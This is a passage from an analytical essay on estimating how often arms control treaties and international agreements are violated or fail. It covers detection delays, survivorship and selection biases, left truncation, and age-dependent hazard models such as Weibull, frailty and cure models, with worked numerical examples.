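A breach on the first day also fits poorly into a hazard rate, because there is no period of compliance before it. It is more natural to treat it as a chance of joining in bad faith. If a share b of members violate the treaty from the start and the rest begin to do so at a constant rate h, the probability that a given member has not violated it by age t is

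S(t) = (1 − b) · exp(−ht)

With b = 5% and h = 0.5% a year, this is 90% after ten years, compared with 95% from h alone. b could easily matter more than h in a new agreement's first decade.

### Correcting for the delay in detection

A simple correction is possible if we know roughly how quickly violations come to light. Let q be the probability that a continuing violation becomes known in any given year. A violation that began a years ago will have come to light by now with probability

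w(a) = 1 − (1 − q)^a

where a = 1 for the latest year. If q is 10%, the chance is 10% for a violation that began in the latest year, 65% for one that began ten years ago, and 88% after twenty years. A recent year without a known violation is therefore weak evidence that nobody started one. The correction gives each party-year the weight w(a) and divides by the weighted total:

corrected rate = known violations ÷ sum of the weights

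Suppose a treaty has bound twenty capable states for twenty years, and two violations have come to light. Without correction, the rate is 2 in 400 party-years, or 0.5% a year. If q is 10%, the weights for one state add up to 12.1 years instead of 20, so the twenty states contribute 242 effective party-years and the rate rises to 0.83%.

| Yearly chance of detection (q) | Effective party-years | Rate with two known violations | Upper 95% bound with none known |
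|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 0.50% | 0.75% |
| 30% | 353 | 0.57% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 242 | 0.83% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 156 | 1.3% | 1.9% |

The correction matters most for young treaties. At a q of 10%, a treaty's first ten years count as only about four, so the analyst of 1985 should have treated ten years without an admitted Soviet violation of the biological weapons ban as about four. In the twenty-year example, though, the small number of violations is still the greater source of uncertainty, because two violations in 242 effective party-years are consistent with annual violation rates from 0.1% to 3.0%.

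The annual chance of detecting a hidden violation, q, is hard to choose. Russia's violation of the INF Treaty gives a second known delay. According to Ford, Russia probably began covert work on the forbidden missile by the mid-2000s and first flew it in 2008. The United States reported for 2010 to 2013 that no issues had arisen under the treaty, then publicly accused Russia in 2014. The delay was about nine years, as in the biological weapons case. Two detections in 18 years of hidden violation suggest a q of about 11%.

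This estimate of q is probably too high because it includes only violations that somebody eventually found. Adding one violation that stayed hidden for twenty years would lower q to about 5%, and nobody can know how many such violations there are. Some may never be found, especially if the state ends the violation and destroys the evidence.

Kaplow points out that a nuclear weapons programme is hardest to detect in its early years, when most of the work could also serve civilian purposes. In some of his tests, he assumes that certain states cannot detect any programme for its first five years. In the example, this assumption would remove the latest five years from the count and give a rate of 2 in 300 party-years, or 0.67%.

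Detection can also become harder as a treaty ages. Koch and colleagues note that inspections under the INF Treaty were due to end in 2001, thirteen years after it took effect and a few years before Russia began its covert work. The end of inspections may have encouraged the violation, although Russia had other reasons to want the missile. More recently, the suspension of inspections under New START left "significant gaps" in what Washington could monitor, according to an American report quoted in Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms*.

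### Why inspected treaties can look worse

Differences in detection make it hard to compare how well different kinds of treaty work. Suppose two treaties each supply the 400 party-years of the earlier example, and their members start violations at the same true rate of 1% a year. If one treaty has inspectors and a q of 30%, about 3.5 violations should be known after twenty years. If the other has no inspectors and a q of 5%, the expected number is about 1.6. The inspected treaty would appear to have more than twice as many violations, even though the true rates are the same.

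This problem affects any attempt to link an agreement's design to compliance. The most direct attempt is Andrew Reddie's dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, *Governing Insecurity*, which introduces the Arms Control Design Dataset. It examines how compliance relates to an agreement's type, membership, form of verification and sunset provisions (clauses that end the agreement on a set date). Reddie finds considerable variation in compliance that existing theories do not explain.

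Some of that variation could come from differences in detection. For example, if a short agreement has a sunset provision, a violation in its last years may not come to light before the agreement and its inspections end. A state that expects the limits to expire soon also has less reason to break them, so a low violation rate in such agreements could mean either that states waited for the limits to expire or that violations went undetected.

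Kaplow's results for the NPT are stronger evidence that inspection helps. In his statistical models, members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons in years when a larger share of them accepted full inspections. Better detection alone would have produced the opposite pattern. But inspection spread during the same decades that the Cold War ended, and his models cannot fully separate the two.

### When one violation makes others likelier

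Kaplow's main argument is that violations depend on one another, whereas all these calculations treat them as independent. Many restraint agreements are bargains in which each state gives something up because it expects others to do the same. Each state would rather cheat if others' compliance fell below some minimum. It can't observe their compliance directly, so it estimates it from the agreement's record. A run of discovered violations lowers its estimate, and if the estimate falls below the state's minimum, it starts to cheat too. A clean record has the opposite effect. Kaplow makes the same case in a later book chapter, *Compliance* (Kaplow 2022), using the example of Japan's repeated reviews of whether to build nuclear weapons.

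To test this, he measured how much the number of NPT violators had changed over the previous three years. Each additional violator roughly doubled the odds that a given member had a weapons programme (interval about 1.5 to 2.7 times). The effect was negligible for most members, which were never likely to want a bomb, and large for the few at real risk. For those states, a shift from a slight fall in the number of violators to a slight rise raised the probability of a programme by about 25 percentage points.

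Part of this link could be automatic, since a state that starts a programme adds itself to the number of violators. The link still holds in the check that best addresses this concern, which counts only violations outside the state's own region. It also holds when Kaplow assumes that some states learn of programmes five years late.

A common cause is harder to rule out. In the early 1990s South Africa, Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes, and no country began a new one during the decade. Kaplow thinks earlier successes encouraged later ones, but the end of the Cold War could have reduced every state's interest in nuclear weapons at once. NPT members responded more strongly to the treaty's record than non-members did, which a general change in world politics would not obviously explain. This supports Kaplow's reading, though his whole analysis depends on nine violators.

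If he is right, an estimate that assumes independent violations overstates the risk of a first violation and understates the risk of later ones, because the historical average mixes calm periods with periods after a known violation. Suppose ten capable states each have a 2% chance of violating an agreement in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 18%, whether or not states react to one another, because nobody has yet cheated. If one violation becomes known and doubles the odds for each of the other nine, the risk for each rises to 3.9%, and the chance of a second violation within a year is 30% instead of 17%. The interval around the NPT rate of 0.16% is also too narrow, because the nine NPT cases are not independent.

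The chain reaction depends on states finding out about violations. Kaplow found no significant effect of the treaty's record in periods when few members accepted full inspections, presumably because a clean record was then weak evidence of compliance. Inspections can therefore discourage cheating but also spread news of it. A violation can stay hidden for years without changing the other parties' conduct, and its discovery then gives them all a reason to reconsider at once. This happened with the INF Treaty, which the United States publicly accused Russia of violating in 2014 and left in 2019. Counting only the American exit dates the failure more than a decade after Russia began work on the missile, while treating the violation and the exit as separate failures counts one breakdown twice.

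## Agreements missing from the record

The datasets omit many agreements that failed early or that states never managed to conclude. When people are more likely to record lasting agreements than short-lived ones, the resulting survivorship bias makes the estimated failure rate too low. Some other gaps make the rate too high, and others matter only when someone applies it to a new kind of agreement.

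### Agreements that states never made

Most arming takes place without any agreed limit. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a problem with inspection. A state will accept limits only if it can check whether its rival is complying, but the inspections may also help it attack the rival more effectively.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. In each period a secret effort succeeds with probability λ, and if it has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability τ. A deal creates a surplus S, because both sides avoid the costs of arming and conflict, and the cheater loses its share once the cheating comes to light. Suppose that arming costs k, and that success is worth G more than being caught. Leaving out a small discount for delay, cheating does not pay if

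[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ λG − k

With invented values of S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the watcher needs a 22% chance of detection per period if λ is 10%, and 63% if λ is 20%. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring. But closer monitoring also reveals more secrets, which limits how much a state can safely accept. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely accept, they make no deal.

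Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took several years to build, so spies could watch the work. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, because reservists and civilian factories could be put to military use. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. The naval treaties, which ended at a rate of 16% a year, therefore set the limits that were easiest to check.

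Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. By contrast, some missing Cold War agreements were only delayed. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded once satellites could count launchers.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure includes all the arming in them, whether or not the problem with inspections caused it. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics as a cause.

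An agreement that never existed cannot fail, so its absence does not bias the failure rate for agreements that states do make. But that rate is too low for the kinds of agreement states have avoided, such as limits on something quick to build, hard to distinguish from civilian work or housed beside military secrets.

### Talks and signatures that came to nothing

Governments negotiated some proposals that never became agreements. After 1945, they discussed putting atomic energy under international bodies with the power to police states. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* calls this idea much more radical than other serious proposals. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*, notes that START III, which was meant to cut long-range nuclear forces further, got only as far as a framework. If ambitious proposals are more likely to stall, their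 absence from the record also makes the estimated failure rate too low for an ambitious agreement.

Counting every breakdown in talks as a failure would overstate the failure rate. The Congressional Research Service records that American and Russian negotiators failed to agree on a short extension of New START in late 2020. A few months later, the two governments extended the treaty for five years. The Alva Myrdal Centre is developing data on negotiations as well as agreements, which could eventually show how often talks succeed.

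For now, the best indication comes from Kreps's list, in which 19 of the 48 agreements proposed since 1945 never took effect. Budlong left these out of her study because they have no lifespan to measure. That is reasonable for estimating a hazard rate, but anyone judging a proposal also needs to consider whether it will take effect. An agreement with a hazard rate of 1% a year has a 74% chance of lasting thirty years once it is in force. If only 60% of proposals take effect, a new proposal has a 44% chance of taking effect and then lasting thirty years.

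Other states sign a treaty and never ratify it. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) measures this ratification gap using the Uppsala database of 128 agreements. Thirty-three states, or 25%, had signed but not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates weapons sales. This was the largest gap in absolute terms, but the shares were slightly higher for the treaty banning nuclear weapons (28%) and the Outer Space Treaty (27%). Newer UN figures, which the paper also gives, put the gap at 25 of 143 states (17%) for the Arms Trade Treaty and 21 of 95 (22%) for the nuclear ban.

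All three treaties are in force, so the record is missing party-years rather than agreements. In April 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States had signed the treaty but never ratified it, so a count of exits by parties would omit this case. States that hesitate to ratify are probably more likely than others to leave, so omitting them makes the exit rate too low for an agreement that cannot work without them.

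Andersson Sundén and colleagues also tested whether a treaty's design explains the gap. The gap was not significantly related to the number of verification mechanisms, the provisions for compliance and disputes, or whether the treaty had two parties or many. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. The researchers suspect that domestic politics matters more, but they base this on individual cases and earlier research, not on their own data.

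This null result is weak evidence that states would ratify a treaty no matter how demanding it was. Negotiators usually drop terms that would drive away the states they need, so treaties that reach signature have already passed one test of acceptability.

### Starting the clock at signature

Counting from signature instead of entry into force adds years of waiting to the record, which lowers the failure rate. According to the dates in *Arms control and disarmament agreements*, a list from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the wait was 1.3 years for the treaty banning nuclear weapons from Southeast Asia, 9.8 years for the Open Skies Treaty and 13.3 years for the treaty creating Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone. But it also adds treaties that never took effect, which raises the rate if they count as failures.

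The table shows both changes applied to two groups of agreements: the six missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the six multilateral bans plus the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

| Clock and cases | Missile treaties | Multilateral treaties |
|---|---|---|
| From entry into force | 6 in 104 years: 5.8% (2.1–12.6%) | 1 in 348 years: 0.29% (0.01–1.6%) |
| From signature, same treaties | 6 in 110 years: 5.5% (2.0–11.9%) | 1 in 362 years: 0.28% (0.01–1.5%) |
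| From signature, with treaties that never took effect | 8 in 126 years: 6.4% (2.7–12.5%) | 3 in 417 years: 0.72% (0.15–2.1%) |

The last row adds SALT II and START II to the missile treaties. SALT II is counted as ending in December 1985, when it was due to expire, and START II in June 2002, when Russia gave it up. The row also adds two multilateral treaties. The 1999 revision of the European treaty is counted as failing when the original collapsed in 2023, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is counted as a failure after thirty years without entering into force. If the test-ban treaty is counted as pending instead, the rate is 0.48%.

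The starting date hardly changes the failure rate for the missile treaties, but including the unratified treaties more than doubles the rate for the multilateral ones. Some unratified treaties still restrained states. Budlong notes that Presidents Carter and Reagan both supported "mutual restraint" under SALT II even though it was never ratified.

Treaty registers also omit restraint that states never put into a treaty. According to Edelman, both sides reduced their deployed non-strategic nuclear weapons through parallel unilateral steps near the end of the Cold War. The Congressional Research Service reports that the George W. Bush administration usually preferred unilateral or ad hoc measures to formal treaties. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political agreement, designed to avoid a vote in the US Senate, and the United States left it within three years.

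If informal agreements are generally easier to abandon, their absence from the record makes the estimated failure rate too low. The direction of this bias is uncertain, because an informal understanding that holds for decades may leave even less trace than one that collapses.

### Agreements that fail before anyone records them

Left truncation occurs when a dataset omits cases that failed before it could have recorded them. For example, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts only international organizations with a secretariat or headquarters, so a body that collapsed before it had either would not appear. Unlike censored agreements, truncated cases leave no trace in the data.

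Suppose twenty agreements take effect in the same year. Four fail at age 1, three at age 2 and three at age 3. Of the other ten, one fails at each of ages 10, 15, 20 and 25, and six are still in force at age 30. A researcher then compiles a dataset of only the agreements that reached age 5.

The ten agreements in the dataset have accumulated 250 agreement-years and four failures, so the naive rate is 4/250, or 1.6% a year. But this rate counts the first five years of each agreement as time at risk, although an agreement that failed in those years could not have entered the dataset.

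The correction counts exposure only from the age at which a case could be observed. If an agreement had to reach age a to be included and lasted to age t, the relevant probability is that of lasting to t given that it had already reached a. With a constant hazard this is exp(−h(t − a)), so the estimate becomes

hazard rate = recorded failures ÷ sum of (t − a)

Removing five years from each of the ten agreements leaves 200 agreement-years and a rate of 2.0%.

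| Estimate | Failures | Agreement-years | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4 | 250 | 1.6% | 0.4–4.1% |
| Exposure from age 5 only | 4 | 200 | 2.0% | 0.5–5.1% |
| All twenty agreements | 14 | 269 | 5.2% | 2.8–8.7% |

The corrected figure is right for agreements that have reached age 5, but it leaves out the ten early failures and would be 2.0% however many there had been. In the first three years the true rate was 10 failures in 49 agreement-years, or 20% a year. Applying the 2.0% rate to a new agreement gives it a 55% chance of lasting thirty years, but only six of the twenty agreements, or 30%, did. Finding the early failures would require a source from the time, such as newspapers or a list of agreements compiled as states signed them.

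The same reasoning applies to the six multilateral bans, which have accumulated 317 agreement-years without an ending. If an analyst picks them because they are still in force, no ban that had ended could have been on the list. None of those years then counts as exposure, and the upper bound of 0.95% a year on their failure rate has no support.

A better test would take an old catalogue and count from its date. If a catalogue from January 1980 listed the five of these bans that were then in force, and no ban that has since ended, the count would give about 235 agreement-years without an ending. The upper bound on the annual failure rate would then be 1.3%.

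### Collapses are easier to remember

Lists drawn from memory can have the opposite bias, because a treaty's collapse makes headlines while a working treaty may go unnoticed outside the region it covers. The Florence Agreement, which limits conventional weapons in the former Yugoslavia, has been in force since June 1996 but is far less famous than the INF Treaty. Leaving four such little-known agreements out of Lippert's European data raised the rate of endings by about two-thirds.

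The size of the error depends on how much more likely people are to remember a failure than an agreement that survived. Suppose 100 agreements began twenty years ago, 20 of them failed after an average of ten years, and 80 are still in force. The true rate is 20 failures in 1,800 agreement-years, or 1.1%. If an expert remembers 90% of the failures but only 30% of the survivors, the expert's list has 18 failures in about 660 agreement-years, a rate of 2.7%.

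The purpose of a list can also bias it towards survivors. In *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) studied what makes arms control treaties succeed, and chose ten treaties partly for their ratifications, compliance and reduction of harm. That may be a sensible way to study how treaties succeed, but a failure rate based on those ten would be too low.

These errors do not reliably cancel out. A list can include every famous collapse and still omit the agreements that failed quietly in their first year. Which way to adjust the rate therefore depends on how the list's compiler chose the cases.

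### States choose treaties they expect to keep

Even a complete list of agreements would be selective, because states decide what to sign. Scholars such as Chayes and Chayes had found that states generally comply with treaties even without strong enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that this finding reflects selection, since most treaties ask for only modest changes from what states would have done anyway. They call the size of that change a treaty's depth.

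They illustrate the problem with two states that would each set tariffs of 100% without a treaty. Deeper cuts bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits do. In their example, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. If states cannot punish cheating heavily, they will tend to sign shallow treaties and comply with them.

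Some of the arms control record fits this. SALT I froze American launchers on land at their existing number, and SALT II would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty was much more ambitious, and states broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. (Downs and colleagues also cite the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began building it after the treaty had ended.)

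The INF Treaty is harder to fit into the argument. It eliminated a class of missiles and still lasted 31 years, although Russia secretly violated it for part of that time. Downs and colleagues accept that some deep agreements have little enforcement, but they doubt this one was as deep as it looks, because the Soviet system, whose arms production it restricted, disappeared soon afterward.

Statistical work on an International Monetary Fund rule offers a more direct test. States that accept Article VIII of the Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Beth Simmons had found in an earlier study that accepting the article made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

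von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the data, which cover up to 133 states from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted the rule imposed restrictions in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for the others. But the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. In those four years, after adjustment for economic conditions, they behaved no differently from states that had already signed.

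She then used a model in which unmeasured causes, such as a government's commitment to open markets, can affect both signing and compliance. In this model, the rule's estimated effect was about 10 to 13 points for states that had recently imposed restrictions and close to zero for the rest. She concluded that the treaty mostly screened states, attracting those already inclined to comply, and did little to constrain them.

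Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Governments that mean to comply are more likely to sign, and signing then gives them more to lose if they later break the treaty. Changes in behavior before signing may also be an effect of the treaty, if governments are preparing for obligations they expect to accept.

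They also showed that most of the drop from 27 points came from other modelling choices, because von Stein's model still gave only 14 to 16 points without the correction for selection. When they compared new signatories with similar states that had not signed, they found an effect of 24 points in the year after signing (95% interval 4 to 43).

That interval is wide enough to include von Stein's estimate, and matching states on measured characteristics cannot rule out the influence of unmeasured ones. The reply gives convincing evidence that treaties can constrain states as well as screen them, but less convincing evidence of how much they constrain. It also provides little evidence about reluctant states, because Simmons and Hopkins left out most non-signatories as unsuitable for comparison, the typical one having only about a 2% estimated chance of signing.

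*The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design* (Böhmelt and Butkutė, 2017) suggests that democratic leaders may avoid environmental treaties with stricter legal obligations because they expect consequences at home if they fail to comply. A demanding restraint agreement may need the states that would find it hard to comply, because some agreements work only if every capable state joins.

Selection therefore makes the historical failure rate too low for a more demanding agreement, even if treaties constrain their members. Suppose 80% of past agreement-years come from shallow agreements with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, and 20% from deep ones with a rate of 4%. The pooled rate is 1.2%, which implies a 70% chance of lasting thirty years, but a new deep agreement would have a 30% chance. Adding more shallow agreements to the dataset would narrow the interval around the pooled rate while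 moving that rate further from the rate for deep agreements.

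## Whether the risk of failure rises or falls with age

A pooled failure rate treats an agreement's second year and its fortieth as equally dangerous. If the hazard rate actually falls with age, a new agreement is riskier than the pooled rate implies, and an old one is safer. If it rises, a long record of success is false comfort. Statisticians call either pattern duration dependence, and they often describe it with the Weibull hazard:

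h(t) = (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1)

Here t is the agreement's age, s sets the timescale in years, and k determines how the hazard changes with age. The hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant at 1/s if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The probability of surviving to age t is exp(−(t/s)^k).

The three invented agreements in this table all have a 67% chance of lasting twenty years.

| k | Hazard at age 1 | At age 5 | At age 20 | At age 50 | Survival to 50 years |
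|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 53% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 10% | 8% |

Even if the twenty-year survival rate were known exactly, the chance of lasting fifty years could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 53%, depending on k. The Weibull form also allows a failure rate that rises or falls with age, but not one that rises and then falls, which may be the pattern for international organizations.

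### Why age might protect an agreement or wear it out

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni draws on research on institutions to give three reasons why the risk of failure would fall as an organization ages. States and other groups adjust their policies and routines to the organization, which makes it harder to leave. The organization accumulates expertise. Other bodies build their practices around it. The International Telecommunication Union, which dates from 1865, probably benefited from all three. Several later bodies in the same field were shorter-lived and eventually handed their functions over to it.

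Sunk investment is only a limited reason to expect the risk of failure to fall with age. Debre and Dijkstra point out that what states spent building an organization should deter them from replacing it, because they would have to pay for a new one. If they simply want to end it, they cannot recover the money either way. For a restraint agreement, past investment may therefore do more to prevent renegotiation than collapse.

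The main reason to expect the hazard to rise with age is that conditions increasingly differ from those in which states made the agreement. Leeds and Savun measured this change for alliances by comparing each year with the year the alliance began. The hazard of an early ending, by violation or renegotiation, was 88% higher once either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10%. It was 53% higher after a change in a member's political institutions and 62% higher after a large fall in outside threat, though the last result depended on the threshold they used for a large fall.

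An older alliance has had more time to pass each of these thresholds. For example, an alliance's hazard might be 2% a year until power shifts and 88% higher afterwards, with a 10% chance of a shift each year. The average hazard across such alliances would then rise from 2% at the start to about 3.1% by year ten and 3.5% by year twenty, even though age itself has no effect on it.

Cheaper technology similarly raises the hazard by increasing the number of states that could break a ban, even if no government becomes less committed. In the earlier example of an agreement that would end if any state left, increasing the number of capable states from two to ten raised the hazard from 1.0% to 4.9% a year.

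Agreements can also become obsolete. The Bank for International Settlements, which seven countries founded in 1930 to handle German war reparations, lost that task within two years. It survived because its statute gave it a second task, cooperation between central banks. A ban on a single weapon usually has no second task, but obsolescence may not weaken it, because members give up nothing by keeping a ban on a weapon that nobody wants any more.

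Fading memory of the original danger could also raise the risk of failure. Leaders who lived through a crisis may accept limits that their successors see as pointless. This is plausible, but none of the datasets measures it.

### What the records show

The best-known finding is Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's conclusion that an organization's immediate risk declines once it has come through a "perilous youth". In the data behind it, an organization's chance of still existing drops sharply over its first three decades, declines more slowly until about fifty years, and then stabilizes.

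Part of that shape would appear even if age made no difference. A constant hazard of 1.3% a year removes 32% of organizations in the first thirty years and another 15% of the original number in the next twenty, because fewer are left to fail. Only the levelling off at around fifty years points to a falling hazard. This evidence comes entirely from organizations founded by 1966, because the data don't follow later ones past that age.

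The first decade does not look especially risky either. The earlier version of the dataset covers at least the first ten years of all 561 organizations. Of these, 47 died within ten years and about 64 in the following ten. That gives a hazard of 0.9% a year in the first decade and at least 1.3% in the second.

The dataset's rules on secretariats and on ten years of disuse may explain some of this, because both hide early failures.

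Her figures for separate periods let readers compare young and old organizations facing the same events. The table gives the periods that lasted about a decade.

| Period | Share of all organizations that died | Share of those under ten years old | Average age of the dead | Average age of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 | 35% | 35% | 22 | 23 |
| 1929–1938 | 22% | 26% | 15 | 22 |
| 1939–1949 | 27% | 55% | 22 | 29 |
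| 1956–1967 | 19% | 16% | 20 | 21 |
| 1968–1978 | 8% | 15% | 9 | 22 |
| 1979–1988 | 6% | 5% | 19 | 22 |
| 1989–1998 | 18% | 10% | 22 | 29 |

She argues that youth is most dangerous in times of upheaval. The Second World War fits, but the 55% probably represents only about ten young organizations. Age did not predict which organizations survived the First World War, and at the end of the Cold War young organizations died less often than the rest. The survivors of that last period were still older on average than the organizations that died, so the deaths must have been concentrated among those past their first decade but not yet old. Together with the rates for the first two decades, this suggests that the risk of failure rises with age at first and falls later.

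Alliances show the opposite pattern. D. Scott Bennett applied a hazard model to 207 alliances from 1816 to 1984 and found that they appeared more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted, contrary to the hypothesis that alliances become institutionalized and therefore safer over time. One reason may be that many alliances have fixed terms. In Leeds and Savun's sample, 70% of alliances specified a term or the conditions for ending the alliance.

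Leeds and Savun used the Cox model for alliances, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used it for withdrawals from organizations. This model leaves the underlying effect of age unspecified, so it produces no estimate of k. Debre and Dijkstra expect age to both raise and lower the risk of failure, because young organizations may never become established, while old ones are less exposed to political fashion but may no longer address a current problem.

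National constitutions provide a larger sample for comparison, since they are also founding texts that later governments can discard. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton studied constitutions written since 1789 and estimated that about 7% fail before age two, half fail by their late teens, and 19% last fifty years. These figures imply an annual failure rate of 3% to 4% at every age, with at most a slight decline after the first two decades. However, constitutions are domestic, so a single government or revolution can replace one.

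The evidence from arms control is very thin. The six missile treaties between Washington and Moscow had two endings in about 53 agreement-years before age ten, and four in about 51 agreement-years after it. The annual hazard therefore doubles, from 3.8% to 7.9%, but even if it were constant, at least four of the six endings would fall in the later years about one time in three.

Fitting a Weibull curve to the six lifespans gives a k of about 1.8, with an approximate 95% interval from 1.0 to 3.4. Estimates of k from such small samples also tend to be too high. Adding the two treaties on underground nuclear tests, which are still in force, lowers k to about 1.4. Three of the six agreements ended on expiry dates written into their texts, so even a clearly rising hazard would not show that the agreements were wearing out.

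### How the average can fall when no agreement gets safer

Suppose half of new agreements are fragile, with a constant 10% risk of failure each year, and half are robust, with a constant 1% risk. Nobody can tell them apart at the start. The fragile ones tend to fail sooner, so robust agreements make up a growing share of those that remain.

| Age | Still in force | Fragile share of those in force | Average hazard |
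|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 64% | 29% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 48% | 14% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 34% | 3% | 1.2% |

The average hazard falls by more than three-quarters over forty years, even though each agreement's own risk stays constant. Differences in fragility that the analyst has not measured, known as unobserved heterogeneity, cause this decline.

The decline is real and useful for forecasting. An agreement from this group that has lasted twenty years has an 86% chance of being robust, and 2.3% is the right estimate of its risk in the next year. But 2.3% is the wrong figure for deciding whether to help an agreement through its early years. If emergency diplomacy kept every agreement in the group alive until year twenty, half of them would still be fragile and the average hazard would still be 5.5%. The hazard would have fallen to 2.3% if age itself had made the agreements safer.

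The oldest organizations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data may be an example of this sorting. Of the 45 organizations that survived 1939–1949, 19 dated from before 1914, and 14 of those still exist. Most handle technical matters such as standards, measurement or the post, and none deals with security or trade. They may have lasted because their age protected them, or because states have never had much reason to close bodies of this kind.

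Sorting can only lower the average hazard, so a rising average, as in Bennett's alliances, cannot come from a mixture of constant hazards. At least some of those alliances must have become more likely to end as they aged, whether because conditions changed or their terms ran out.

### Frailty and cure models

Statisticians have two main ways of modelling hidden differences. A frailty model gives each agreement its own multiplier, Z, so that its hazard is Z times a common baseline. Nobody observes Z, but the model assumes that it follows a particular distribution, often a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of θ. If the baseline is a constant h, the average hazard among agreements still in force at age t is

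h / (1 + θht)

With h = 3% and θ = 1, the average starts at 3%, reaches 1.5% at about year 33 and falls to 1% at about year 67. A larger θ means greater differences between agreements and a faster decline.

However, a set of identical agreements whose hazards really fell along this curve would produce the same data. Each agreement fails only once, so lifespans alone cannot separate the two explanations, however many agreements are observed. Telling them apart requires other information, such as measured features of the agreements or the lifespans of several agreements between the same states. Washington and Moscow concluded six missile treaties, but few other pairs of rivals have such a record.

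Leeds and Savun fitted a gamma frailty model to their 304 alliances and report that they could rule out unobserved heterogeneity. That is a strong conclusion, because such a test can easily miss moderate differences in a small sample. The test also concerns only the differences that remained after they accounted for power, political institutions, treaty design and other measured features, so someone with only a list of treaties and dates could not assume that the agreements were alike.

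A cure model makes a sharper distinction. It assumes that some cases will never fail, as some patients never relapse. In the version that Williford sets out, a share p of cases can fail, and the survival probability for the whole population is

S(t) = p · Su(t) + (1 − p)

where Su(t) is the survival probability of those that can fail. Su(t) declines towards zero, so S(t) levels off at 1 − p. This would suit a collection of treaties that includes some bans on weapons nobody wants. It also lets a researcher ask whether a feature such as inspection makes an agreement permanently safe or merely delays its failure.

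A survival curve that flattens well above zero, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's does, may be a sign that some agreements will never fail. But Williford warns that a study may have many survivors because it has not run long enough. The data cannot show whether a particular survivor is immune or has not failed yet, and he thinks the choice of a cure model, which assumes that some cases never fail, should rest mainly on theory.

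His model also sets Su(t) to zero after the last observed failure, so it treats every case that has outlasted the oldest failure as immune. Among the missile treaties and the multilateral bans, the oldest agreement to end was 31 years old. A model fitted to that record would classify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, at 56 years, as certain never to end.

A small sample can tell us little about whether the risk of failure changes with age. For example, suppose 60% of agreements have a hazard of 3% a year and the other 40% never fail. The share that survives fifty years is almost the same as if every agreement had a constant hazard of about 1.3% a year.

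| Age | Survival if 40% never fail | Survival with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 88% |
| 20 | 73% | 78% |
| 50 | 53% | 53% |
| 100 | 43% | 29% |

With thirty agreements, the standard error on each survival figure would be about 6 to 9 percentage points, larger than any gap in the first fifty years. Even a century of data would not reliably separate the two. The choice between them matters most for very long forecasts, where the data help least.

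### Age, period and founding date

The risk of failure can also appear to change with age because of when an agreement began and what has happened since. Suppose the hazard is 3.4% a year in the 1940s and 0.5% in every other decade, regardless of age, which is roughly the contrast between the 1940s and the 1980s for international organizations. Bodies founded in 1930 would face the higher hazard in their second decade and the lower one from then on, so they would appear to grow safer with age. Bodies founded in 1900 would face the higher hazard in their fifth decade, so they would appear to grow more fragile.

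Comparing organizations within one period, as the table of deaths does, deals with this problem. But the older organizations in any period are also those that states founded earlier, perhaps for different purposes. Age equals the current year minus the founding year, so no statistical model can separate steady trends in all three without an outside assumption. Researchers can assume, for instance, that the founding date does not matter once they account for an organization's purpose and membership.

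Arms control allows few such comparisons. The missile treaties all belong to one rivalry, which ran from the Cold War to the war in Ukraine. Most of the long-lived multilateral bans date from 1961 to 1975. If those bans prove durable, the reason could be their age, or that two superpowers agreed on them when both wanted limits.

### Renewal dates and effects that change with age

The hazard of a fixed-term treaty jumps whenever the treaty comes up for renewal. Suppose an agreement has ten-year terms, a 0.5% chance of failing in any year, and an additional 20% chance of not being renewed at the end of each term. Its average hazard over the decade is 2.7% a year, and most of that comes from the renewal. Applying the average to every year would give the agreement a 78% chance of surviving its first nine years, when the true chance is 96%.

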